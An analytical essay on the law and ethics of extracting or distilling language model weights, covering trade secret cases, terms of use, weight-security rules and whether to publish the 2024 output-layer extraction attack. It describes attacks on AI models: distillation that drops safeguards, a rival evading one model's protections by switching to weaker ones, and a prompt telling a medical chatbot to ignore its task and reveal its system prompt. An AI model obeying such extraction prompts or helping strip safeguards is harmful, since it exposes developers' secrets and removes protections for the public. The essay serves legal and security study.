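Theft and distillation can both produce a capable model without safeguards. A thief can remove the safeguards that come with a stolen model, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* that a distilled copy can acquire a model's capabilities without its safety measures. This is plausible because a developer can keep the useful answers and discard the refusals. Anthropic adds that in its own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied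 exchanges contained little about those subjects. The developer of a distilled model can still choose to train safeguards into it.

A lead of a few months can also be valuable because it gives a company time to earn back some of its training costs. If the model is unusually good at finding security flaws, the lead also gives software makers time to fix them before everyone has a similar tool. For that purpose, the cybersecurity gap of six to seven months is more relevant than the general gap of about three. The value of a lead is a reason to protect a new model carefully, but a much weaker reason to protect one that openly available models have already overtaken.

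The case for secrecy is strongest when a company does not sell access to a model, because outsiders then have no outputs to copy. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. The absence of detected attempts is weak evidence by itself, but it is to be expected if few outsiders can prompt the models.

Safeguards can have a similar effect on a single ability. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up because the model's protections degraded the results. Zhipu then switched, it says, to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu considered weaker. Fable's protections would do little against someone who stole its weights, because the thief could retrain the model to use those skills freely.

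## How trade secret law, contracts and AI regulation treat weights

Breaking into a company's servers and copying its weights is a crime in most countries. The law is much less clear about someone who pays for ordinary queries and calculates some of the weights from the answers. As of May 2026, Tishler (*Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, 2026) knew of no published decision directly on distillation. No court appears to have ruled on extracting a layer of a model's weights either.

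A developer can use trade secret law even against people who never promised it anything, but only if the information qualifies as a secret and someone obtained it improperly. A contract is easier to enforce but binds only the people who agreed to it. Copyright and anti-hacking laws might also apply, though both fit extraction poorly.

### The legal test for a trade secret

The US federal definition is in section 1839 of Title 18 of the US Code, which the government publishes on its website govinfo. It covers almost any business or technical information, including formulas, designs and codes, so both weights and widths are eligible. The information must then meet three conditions:

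- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value, "actual or potential", because others do not generally know it.
- Others cannot readily ascertain it through proper means.

"Others" means people who could profit from the information. Congress replaced "the public" with this wording in 2016. A developer therefore can't argue that its output layer is protected because most people don't know linear algebra, since rival developers do.

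The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) has a similar definition, which looks at what is known to people who normally deal with that kind of information. The table applies the US conditions to the three secrets:

| | Valuable because it is secret? | Reasonable measures? | Hard to ascertain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Yes, unless free models are as good | Usually | Yes |
| Output layer | Doubtful | Depends on what the API exposes | Not where the cheap attack works, if it is a proper means |
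| Width | Doubtful | Depends on what the API exposes | Even easier than the layer |

Tishler thinks the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the definition of a trade secret, which seems right. But the test concerns the value of keeping the weights secret, not the cost of training them, so weights may no longer qualify once a free model performs better.

The value of an output layer is harder to show, because a rival can't run it. The developer's best argument is probably that the layer has potential value, since it might help someone extract the next layer. The case for the width is weaker still, because developers used to publish the widths of their models.

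Whether a company's secrecy measures count as reasonable depends on what it knew. In Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges write that courts have traditionally looked for confidentiality agreements, restricted access, staff training and similar precautions. They point out that precautions suited to physical robbery are not reasonable against digital piracy, and they expect that courts may ask more of AI companies, such as testing their models against extraction.

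Before March 2024, a company could fairly have argued that nobody knew its API was exposing a layer of its model. A company that still offered logprobs and logit bias without restrictions would find that much harder to argue. But the law requires only reasonable precautions, and OpenAI's partial fix may well meet that standard because it blocked the cheap attack, even though a slower one remained possible.

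### Is a $12 layer readily ascertainable?

The attack on OpenAI's babbage model recovered its output layer for $12. Judged by price alone, the layer would be very easy to ascertain. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret*, which is used in California's federal courts, requires that the information be "actually secret". That seems an odd description of the layer if any customer can compute it in a weekend.

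Still, devising the attack took a team of specialists, and apparently nobody had managed it before. The layer became easy to obtain only when the method was published. Publishing a method could therefore end the legal protection of every layer it can still extract, even if nobody publishes the layers themselves. Layers it can no longer extract, because the developer has changed its API, would keep their protection.

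The Weil lawyers compare the problem to compiled software. A company can sell a program to millions of people and keep its source code as a trade secret, because reconstructing the source code is difficult. If reconstructing it became easy, the protection would be in doubt.

The ease of the attack matters only if querying is a proper means of acquiring the weights. Section 1839 defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and "breach or inducement of a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy". It excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquisition.

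The 2024 attack appears to be reverse engineering, since a customer pays for a product, studies what it does and works out how it was made. Tishler sets out the opposing argument that a company offering access only through an API has chosen not to release the model, so extracting it is unlike buying a machine and taking it apart. This argument has some merit, since the customer never owns a copy. But reverse engineering nearly always recovers something the seller chose not to reveal, so that choice can't make the extraction improper.

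A way of obtaining a trade secret can also be legal but improper. In *Trade secrets and software*, Hollaar (2004) describes what he calls an extreme case, in which a federal appeals court condemned photographing an unfinished chemical plant from an airplane. The owner could hardly have put a roof over the whole site during construction. A company can stop its API from leaking a layer much more easily, by changing a setting.

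### Whether the terms of use make it improper

Most developers' terms forbid reverse engineering. Does breaking that promise turn a proper means into an improper one?

Camilla Hrdy, a law professor writing for the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law, notes that courts in some trade secret cases have treated a knowing violation of terms of use as improper by definition. The Weil lawyers think courts may treat prompts designed to extract secrets the same way, especially if the prompts violate the platform's terms. Tishler calls the question open.

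The narrower reading seems better. The statute refers to breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but a customer who promises not to reverse engineer a model has not promised to keep anything secret, and the developer has told the customer nothing in confidence. The broader reading would also let any seller cancel the exception for reverse engineering by adding a sentence to its terms. The developer's best reply is that the exception covers only "lawful" means, and that breaking a contract is not lawful.

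European law supports such a ban more firmly. Article 3 of the directive allows "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public, or of one lawfully in someone's possession if no valid legal duty limits what that person may acquire from it. The preamble accepts that a contract can forbid reverse engineering, although other laws may limit such contracts. It is unclear whether a hosted model is either kind of product, because customers use it without possessing it and Article 3 refers to a "product or object", not a service. Article 3 also permits any other practice that conforms to honest commercial practices, which might help an academic who reports a flaw more than a competitor who exploits it.

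In both the United States and Europe, a developer has a much easier trade secret case against someone who lied to get access. US law lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so a researcher who opens one account under their real name is in a far better position than the operators of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported.

### Cases about robots, quotes and prompts

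The closest American precedents concern programs that collected data from websites. In the Eastern District of Virginia's *Physicians Interactive v. Lathian Systems* (2003), a company accused a competitor of attacking its servers with a "software robot" for more than 30 hours, at about 2.4 commands per second, or roughly 260,000 commands in total. Greenberg Traurig's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* describes a 2003 case, evidently this one, in which the court found misappropriation even though the website had no explicit restrictions on use. The court ruled on a preliminary injunction, before any trial.

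*Compulife v. Newman* is a more important case. Compulife sold software for comparing life insurance quotes and let the public look up quotes on a website. The defendants' bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside a judgment on Compulife's trade secret claim and sent the case back for new findings, according to Justia's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2020). The court reasoned that the whole database could be a secret even though no single quote was, and that it "may well be" improper to use a bot to take more quotes than any human could. Proskauer reports that in August 2024 the same court upheld a finding that the defendants were liable.

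McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, criticised the first decision, calling it the first by a federal appeals court in more than half a decade to expand liability for web scraping. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend the decision to distillation.

Extracting a layer from a model the size of LLaMA 7B takes about 33 million queries, similar to the number in *Compulife*, but the court's reasoning applies poorly to extraction. Compulife had implicitly invited people to look up quotes by hand, so using a robot exceeded the invitation, whereas an API is meant for software and the AI company charges for each request. The defendants also took pieces of the secret itself, because the quotes made up the database, while an attacker has to calculate the output layer from logits, which are not pieces of it. Distillation is closer to *Compulife*, since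 a rival collects the company's answers in bulk to build a competing service.

OpenEvidence sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025, alleging that Pathway tried to get OpenEvidence's medical chatbot to reveal its system prompt. The case looked likely to produce the first ruling on a language model. In one alleged message, the user asked about a drug's side effects, then told the model to ignore the question and give its system prompt instead. Pathway argued that prompting a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra.

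No judge decided whether that was right. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was already suing over similar conduct, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence therefore dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 and planned to pursue its allegations in the Doximity suit.

According to Steptoe, the defendants in the Doximity case argued that the system prompt was not a secret if anyone could ask for it. OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade secret and copyright claims, but its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss. Hughes reported in October 2026 that the two companies had settled (*OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

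In its third suit, the closest to extraction, OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of asking its model more than 600 carefully chosen questions in order to imitate it. It relied on contract, false advertising and unfair competition, and made no trade secret claim. Steptoe suggests this may be because anyone who uses a model can see its answers. The case also settled, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported. These retreats suggest that OpenEvidence's lawyers had more confidence in its contracts than in trade secret law, but parties drop claims for many reasons.

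Other litigation from 2026 has not filled the gap. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, but in a dispute over a charitable trust. In June, a federal judge dismissed xAI's own trade secret suit against OpenAI, which was about hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The judge ruled that asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging them to steal secrets.

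In May 2026, the regulator in Hangzhou, China, fined an insider 350,000 yuan for leaking a model's secrets. China IP Law Update's *China’s SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* describes the case. While working as a senior algorithm expert at an AI company in the city, Sun set up a second company in his spouse's name and sent it prompt templates, review rules and data-labelling instructions. The second company used them to build a similar model for a specialised field.

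The Hangzhou case shows that material other than source code can qualify as a trade secret in China. Weights very probably can too, since China's 2026 trade secret provisions, as quoted by the National Law Review, list data and algorithms among the technical information they cover. But Sun had signed a confidentiality agreement, so the case offers no guidance on a customer who learns something by asking questions.

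### What publication does to a secret

Publication usually destroys a trade secret, because the information becomes generally known, but this does not excuse the publisher. Under section 1839, a person is liable for disclosing a secret if they obtained it by improper means, or if they knew or had reason to know that someone else had. A court can award damages for the owner's losses and the publisher's gains, or a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award an additional sum of up to twice that amount. An owner who sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees.

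Suppose a researcher posts a model's output layer online and a startup uses it. If the researcher obtained the layer properly, neither has misappropriated anything. If the researcher obtained it improperly, the startup's liability depends on what it knew and on whether the layer was still secret when the startup got it. Tishler raises a similar problem about a startup that builds on a free model, then learns that its makers distilled it in violation of another company's terms. The rules on innocent recipients assume that secrets pass from one identifiable person to another, and it is unclear how they apply to a file that anyone can download.

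A California case about DVDs suggests how a court might treat people who receive a secret after it has spread. Programmers had worked out the secret method for unscrambling films, allegedly by reverse engineering software whose licence forbade it, and hundreds of people posted the result online. In 2004 a state appeals court lifted an order against one of them, Andrew Bunner, because the industry had not shown that the method was still secret when he posted it.

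Publishing an extraction method is legally safer than publishing the extracted weights, because the method is the researchers' own work and discloses nothing that belonged to the developer. Carlini and colleagues also had OpenAI's permission, and disclosing or using a trade secret is misappropriation only without the owner's "express or implied consent".

### Why copyright is a doubtful alternative

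Copyright protects original expression, and in the United States it requires a human author. An algorithm sets a model's weights during training, so no person writes them. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* says that weights are hard to characterise as a literary work and that, according to some recent commentary, they may not qualify for copyright.

Copyright protects compiled software, even though a machine produces it, because the compiler translates a program that somebody wrote. Training has no comparable text to translate, so a developer's case for copyright in weights is weaker. The developer might do better to point to its creative choices in selecting the training data, though those choices would be hard to identify in the weights.

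Even if copyright protected weights, extracting them might not infringe it. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect what a program does, and that a lawful user may study and test a program to learn the ideas behind it. The 2024 attack also produces an unusual kind of copy. It recovers a layer only up to symmetry, so the attacker's file need not contain any number from the original.

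### Contracts and hacking laws

A contract claim avoids most of these difficulties, because the developer does not have to prove that anything was secret. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to reverse engineer its services or try to discover the "underlying components" of its models, except where the law does not allow such a ban. According to Tishler, OpenAI also prohibits using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models". Google's terms for the Gemini API list "parameter weights" among the things customers may not extract. OpenEvidence's terms banned "prompt injection hacking and other methods designed to extract proprietary code and information".

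An output layer is clearly an underlying component, so extracting one would break OpenAI's terms. Measuring a width probably would too, although a width is only a fact about a component. A researcher who does either without permission could be sued. But damages normally depend on the developer's loss, and it would be hard to show that publishing a width cost the developer much. The developer is more likely to close the researcher's account, which could end a project that depends on the model. The contract does not bind people who only read the paper.

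Criminal liability is the most frightening possibility but probably the least likely for an ordinary customer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing access they already have. Lower courts had been moving the same way, and McCarthy cites *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, about scraping public profiles, and *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which the researchers who sued wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination.

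Someone who sends documented requests with their own paid account uses only the parts of the system that the company has opened to them. The legal risk rises if they use another person's credentials, or open a new account after the company has told them to stop. Companies can also sue under the Act, but they generally must show at least $5,000 in losses, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion.

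In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline cases about good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. Research like Carlini and colleagues', who found a leak and reported it, fits this definition well. But Finlayson and colleagues wanted to help customers check on providers, which a prosecutor could argue is not a search for a security flaw.

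The policy is helpful, but it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. Some researchers have therefore asked developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.

### Laws that require developers to guard weights

The rules discussed so far let developers choose whether to protect their weights. Newer laws require some developers to protect them, on the ground that stolen weights could endanger other people.

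The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Developers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly the third of RAND's five security levels. The code suggests measures such as encrypting weights, restricting who can access them and limiting the rate of output from interfaces that have access to them.

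California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company whose weights were stolen might therefore not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

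In January 2025, the US government put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. In May, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

These laws regulate weights because of the harm they could enable, so they don't cover the same models as trade secret law. The European code exempts a model from its security commitments if anyone can download a more capable one, because stealing the weaker model would give a thief no new ability to cause harm. The weaker model's weights could still be a trade secret if they had some commercial value, for instance because the model was unusually cheap to run.

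Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a developer to hide a model's width, and the AI Act requires developers to document a model's architecture and number of parameters and give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. Steptoe warns that such disclosure duties can undermine secrecy, although officials have to keep the documents confidential.

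## Arguments for and against publishing an extraction attack

The law probably allows researchers with honest access to publish a method for extracting a layer, but it does not settle whether they should. Carlini and colleagues defend publication briefly in their paper. Filled out with reasons that security researchers often give, the argument has five premises:

1. The weakness exists whether or not anyone reports it.
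2. If these researchers had not found it, someone else would have, perhaps someone malicious.
3. Publication leads to repair.
4. An attack on a commercial product persuades developers when results on small networks do not.
5. Customers and other developers are entitled to know.

### A weakness that exists anyway

Cryptographers have spent decades designing ciphers so that someone who can encrypt any text they like still learns nothing about the key. Customers of a hosted language model are in a similar position, because they choose the inputs and see the outputs but not the weights. Language models weren't designed to keep their weights secret under these conditions, and Nicholas Carlini said in a podcast interview that it would be "wildly surprising" if a model happened to hide its weights as well as a cipher hides its key (Security Cryptography Whatever, *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas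 Carlini*, 2025).

Carlini's argument is a good reason to expect leaks, but a leak does no harm until someone knows about it. The danger depends on how many people want to exploit it and know how, and publication increases the number who know how. Readers also can't tell from Carlini's argument which leaks are practical. His own earlier attack on small networks needed inputs with 64-bit precision, which he says no real service accepts. Readers learned something much more useful from the 2024 paper, which showed that one particular leak worked on a commercial model for $12.

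So the first premise is true, but it supports publication only if attackers would have learned of the leak anyway.

### Whether someone else would have found it

Carlini and colleagues think others would have found the leak even if they hadn't published it. They point out that Finlayson and colleagues found it independently, and that the two papers came out within weeks of each other.

The coincidence suggests that experts who looked for this leak were likely to find it. It doesn't show how many malicious people were looking, and the number who found it depends on that too. Both research teams could hope to publish what they found, but a criminal has almost no use for an output layer.

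Rival companies are a more realistic worry. The 2024 paper revealed a leak in OpenAI's products, and nine of the fourteen people who wrote it worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor. Another competitor could have found the same leak and kept quiet. Anthropic's accusation that other companies targeted Claude's reasoning traces suggests that some rivals do go after withheld information when it is useful to them. However, a very similar method was published in 2021, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it on a commercial language model before 2024.

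People sometimes also argue for publishing an attack because another researcher will publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every team could excuse itself by pointing to the others. This seems right as a general rule, but a team that knows another group will publish the same attack next week protects nobody by staying silent. It would do better to agree on a publication date with that group.

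### Whether publication leads to repair

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response to the 2024 attack. Carlini and colleagues held back their paper until the fixes were in place, so the private report led to the fixes, perhaps together with the prospect of publication. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examined 312 flaws in Java software and found that most vendors likewise release a fix before they announce the flaw.

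*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, estimated that disclosing a security flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, if it had not already done so. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, disclosure would raise the chance to nearly 5%, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to a little over 20. The study used records from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. It also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed.

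The result is open to dispute. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted data from 2001 to 2003 that the same researchers had made available, and argued that the plot contradicts the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A plain plot can mislead if the flaws that became public early were also harder to fix, so the statistical estimate probably deserves more weight. But that estimate describes vendors of twenty years ago, many of whom had less practice handling such reports than OpenAI or Google has today.

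Publicity also informs attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured this with 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers that have no legitimate visitors, so that nearly any traffic they receive is suspicious. They picked 328 known software flaws at random and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of about a week, between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret when the study began. The table shows the estimated change in attacks per computer per day:

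| Event | Simple comparison | Comparing each flaw only with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| The vendor patches a published flaw | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| The vendor patches a secret flaw | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Publishing a flaw increased attacks according to both methods, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws. Nearly all of the estimated increase of 0.74 comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, and in each of these the standard error is about as large as the effect. A third method, which also accounts for the time since publication, puts the number of attacks prevented by patching a published flaw at about 31 a day. This is hard to believe because the average flaw attracted less than one attack a day.

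Attackers learned from the patches. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor changed, and many users are slow to install the new version. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when there was a patch and 40 days when there was not.

Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a later study of 473 exploited flaws, which found that releasing working attack code before a patch gives criminals a head start and does not make companies fix the problem more urgently. This is strong evidence against publishing an attack before the flaw is fixed, but weaker evidence against publishing afterwards, especially for a hosted model. When the provider changes its API, every customer gets the change immediately, so an attacker who studies the change has no unpatched copies to attack.

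Publishing an attack can direct attention to a weakness, but it does not guarantee that anyone can fix it. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalls how researchers showed that tiny changes to a picture of a cat could make a model label it guacamole. Hundreds or thousands of papers on defences followed. Yet *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, describes progress on even such "toy" problems as slow, often because researchers tested the defences badly.

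Repairs also limit features that customers have used for legitimate purposes, such as imitating the effect of further training without paying for it. The show notes to Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, another interview with Carlini, include a joke that anyone who misses logit bias and the scores for each token can blame him, though OpenAI restricted logit bias and did not remove it.

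The two largest providers had already acted, so publishing mostly benefited smaller providers, who could check their own interfaces, and other researchers, who could work on better defences. The noise defence that Boyle and colleagues published in 2026 was designed to stop this kind of attack, and they could hardly have tested it without knowing how the attack works.

### Why researchers attack real products

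Carlini and colleagues write that they never expected to steal a whole model. They wanted to show conclusively that model stealing is a practical problem as well as an academic one. In their conclusion, they accept that studying attacks on networks with three layers and 100 neurons is useful, but argue that researchers must at some point test whether attacks work on the largest models in use.

The 2024 demonstration gave developers new information. Earlier attacks did not work on language models, so developers had good reason not to change their APIs in response to them. The new information is a better defence of the demonstration than the claim that developers ignored a decade of warnings until someone attacked their own products.

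This premise supports attacking a real product more than it supports publishing the attack, because OpenAI could confirm the results in private. Publication matters for persuading everyone else, such as a developer who assumes an interface is safe because the biggest companies offer the same one. The logprobs and logit bias settings looked harmless, and Carlini and colleagues present the attack as a lesson in how small design decisions can affect the security of a whole system.

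Carlini has also discussed his motives, including in a 2024 essay called *Why I Attack*. He told Latent Space that he likes attacking things, and that his day job is to show that models have lots of problems and that people probably shouldn't use them in many situations. He told Security Cryptography Whatever that he moved into machine learning in 2016 because there was little work on its security and the field seemed promising. People who enjoy breaking things and build careers on it may overestimate how much good it does, which is a reason to check the benefits independently but not an argument against publishing.

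### Who is entitled to know

Other developers have the strongest claim to be told about an extraction attack, because their models may have the same leak and they can fix it. Researchers cannot warn all these developers privately, because some models are hosted by companies the researchers have never heard of.

Customers have a weaker claim in this case, because someone who uses a model to summarise documents is no worse off if a stranger can calculate its output layer. Their claim is much stronger if the leak exposes their own data or if they need the information to check what they are paying for.

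People can have a right to know about a risk without having a right to know how to exploit it. Researchers can often describe a flaw in general terms, but that would have been difficult here. A warning that logprobs and logit bias together reveal a model's last layer would have been enough for a competent mathematician to reconstruct much of the attack.

### The costs of publishing

The main objection is that publication lowers the skill an attacker needs. Repeating the 2024 attack, for instance, is much easier than devising it was. Shevlane and Dafoe say the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the result but not to have discovered it. Publishing code extends the zone to less skilled people, and publishing a finished tool extends it further.

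The usual reply to the concern that publishing an attack helps attackers is that they manage without help. In an SC Media article about attacks on business software, the security researcher Mador says that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch and sell the result on underground forums. He adds that withholding sample attack code may make it harder for defenders to detect real attacks. The usual reply is true of skilled attackers but doesn't address the less skilled ones. For the output layer, a better reply is that attackers who need a published method can do very little with the layer once they have it.

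A second objection is that publication helps attackers for as long as the leak lasts, and a leak that comes from a model's architecture may last for years because it is hard to remove. The 2024 attack uses a leak of this kind. Developers can hide it by restricting the API, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that developers can hide all information about logits in the long run, because customers want it and attackers may infer it in other ways.

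Finally, publishing an attack harms the developer without its consent. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) reports that software companies lose market value when someone announces a flaw in their products. A developer may also have to pay engineers to change its API, and may lose legal protection for layers that anyone can now extract.

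If this objection means that nobody may cost a company money without its consent, it is too broad, because it would also rule out a newspaper's truthful report that a car has bad brakes. The objection is much stronger against publishing the extracted weights. Readers can learn that the attack works, check the mathematics and fix their own systems without seeing any of the weights from OpenAI's model, so publishing them would harm OpenAI further for almost no benefit.

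### Is AI different from ordinary software?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly in response to an argument about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news or fake reviews. Critics replied, using familiar arguments from computer security, that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a version of GPT-2 to show how easy it was to build one.

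Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments work for software because software is unusually easy to defend. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and the internet delivers it automatically. Flaws are also common enough that attackers could probably find one themselves. Publication helps defenders more than attackers under these conditions, but the conditions do not hold everywhere. For example, a centrifuge design would have helped a country in the 1960s build a nuclear bomb but not defend against one.

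They think misuse of AI is often closer to the centrifuge than to the software flaw, because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can fix. A program that detects fake voices might help, but it could mean monitoring ordinary calls and sometimes flagging real people. Attackers can also learn to evade detectors. When the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector first trained on many of them.

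They also expect that large technology companies would often discover a weakness themselves, so publishing it would teach attackers more than it would teach defenders. They tentatively conclude that, judged by security alone, publication does more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases.

Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria suggest that extraction attacks are mostly an exception to their general argument. Their example of a fix that someone can impose centrally is a change to a website's code, and a change to an API is the same kind of fix. The prediction about large companies is half right here. Google DeepMind's own staff helped discover the leak, but OpenAI had apparently not closed it before the researchers got in touch. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public oversight of AI companies, so a paper could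 fail their test and still be worth publishing.

The exception would not cover an attack that revealed the full weights of a model that could help criminals. An API change would stop further extraction but would not affect copies already taken. The harm would then spread to people and institutions that have no simple fix, the situation that worries Shevlane and Dafoe.

### Locks that nobody can patch

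Physical locks test the argument well, because a lockmaker cannot send a repair to locks that are already in people's doors.

For decades, the London firm Bramah displayed a lock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Alfred Hobbs, an American in London to promote a competitor's locks, picked it during the Great Exhibition of 1851 after about 51 hours of work over 16 days. He had already opened a famous lock by Chubb, another English maker, in under half an hour. The demonstrations caused a public controversy over whether it was responsible to expose such weaknesses. Hobbs's defenders argued that burglars already knew more about picking locks than anyone could teach them.

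The Bramah demonstration is easy to defend. Few burglars could spend 51 hours picking a lock, so it gave them little practical help, while buyers learned that the lock could be picked. It also supports the premise about commercial products, since no test on a model lock could have answered Bramah's challenge. The Chubb demonstration is harder to defend, because a burglar might well have the half hour needed to pick that lock.

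In 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze published an attack that required much less skill. Many offices and apartment buildings have a separate key for each door and a master key that opens every door. At each position along the key, each lock accepts either the height on its own key or the height on the master key. Someone with an ordinary key can therefore make copies that differ from it at only one position, and try each possible height there. When a new height opens the door, they have found the master key's height at that position and can move on to the next. For a lock with six positions and seven heights, this takes at most 6 × 6 = 36 tries, compared with 7⁶ = 117,649 possible keys.

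Blaze acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the dispute as a culture clash, because Blaze came from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal.

The locksmiths' complaint was reasonable, because thousands of tenants and employees already had the one key that the attack requires, and replacing the locks was expensive. But building owners could still use the information, for example by putting a separate lock on the most important rooms. Publishing the attack was therefore defensible, though much less clearly so than publishing Hobbs's attack on the Bramah lock.

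Publishing the 2024 extraction attack was easier to justify than publishing Blaze's attack or the opening of the Chubb lock, because the providers could repair their own systems and outsiders had little to lose. Publishing an attack on a model built into devices that its maker can no longer update would be harder to justify, as it was with the locks.

### When consequences and duties disagree

The arguments so far mostly weigh benefits against harms, but some people think that researchers also have duties that do not depend on the consequences. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) invented a case in which the two approaches lead to different conclusions.

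In a hypothetical case, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant that nobody can fix because the manufacturer has gone out of business. They can tell everyone or no one. Nobody will ever exploit the flaw, and publishing it would teach other researchers nothing. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life, but some patients who hear about the flaw will refuse the implant or have it removed, and others will live in fear.

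Someone who judges only by consequences should stay silent, because disclosure would shorten lives and prevent no attacks. But on a view based on duties and rights, patients have a right to informed consent about what is in their bodies, so disclosure is right even if most of them would rather not know.

Carlini mentions that a hospital might train a model on its patients' scans and share it with hospitals that lack specialists. Suppose researchers discover that the model can reveal some of the scans, that nobody can recall the copies, and that nobody will ever exploit the leak. Disclosure might lead the other hospitals to abandon a useful model, so the consequences are a reason to stay silent. The researchers' duty to the people in the scans is a reason to disclose, because those people have a right to know that others hold copies of their private data.

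Researchers who judge by duties and those who judge by consequences could agree to publish the method of an attack on an output layer and withhold the extracted weights. The layer contains no obvious private information, and nobody has consented to a risk that they misunderstood. The developer might claim a right to its secrets, but a duty to respect that right would mainly forbid publishing the weights.

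Kohno and colleagues designed their case to produce disagreement and do not say which side is right. Real researchers rarely know that nobody will exploit a flaw, and they usually have more than two options. In a simpler scenario where the manufacturer still exists, Kohno and colleagues find that both approaches clearly favour telling it before the public. The choice becomes harder if the manufacturer would ignore the flaw and go to court to block publication, because a private warning would then leave users exposed and stop researchers from warning them.

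### When the case for publication succeeds

The case for publishing an extraction attack is strongest when someone can act on the information and attackers can do little with it. If the affected developers can close the leak centrally, researchers should normally give them time to do so before publishing. Publication then helps developers nobody thought to contact and researchers who work on defences.

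If nobody can fix the weakness, publication needs a different justification. It may be enough that the people at risk can protect themselves, as building owners could, or that they have a right to know about a danger to their own bodies or data. It is not enough that the weakness already exists. A general expectation that others will find it is also not enough, unless there is some reason to think that people who would misuse it are looking for it.

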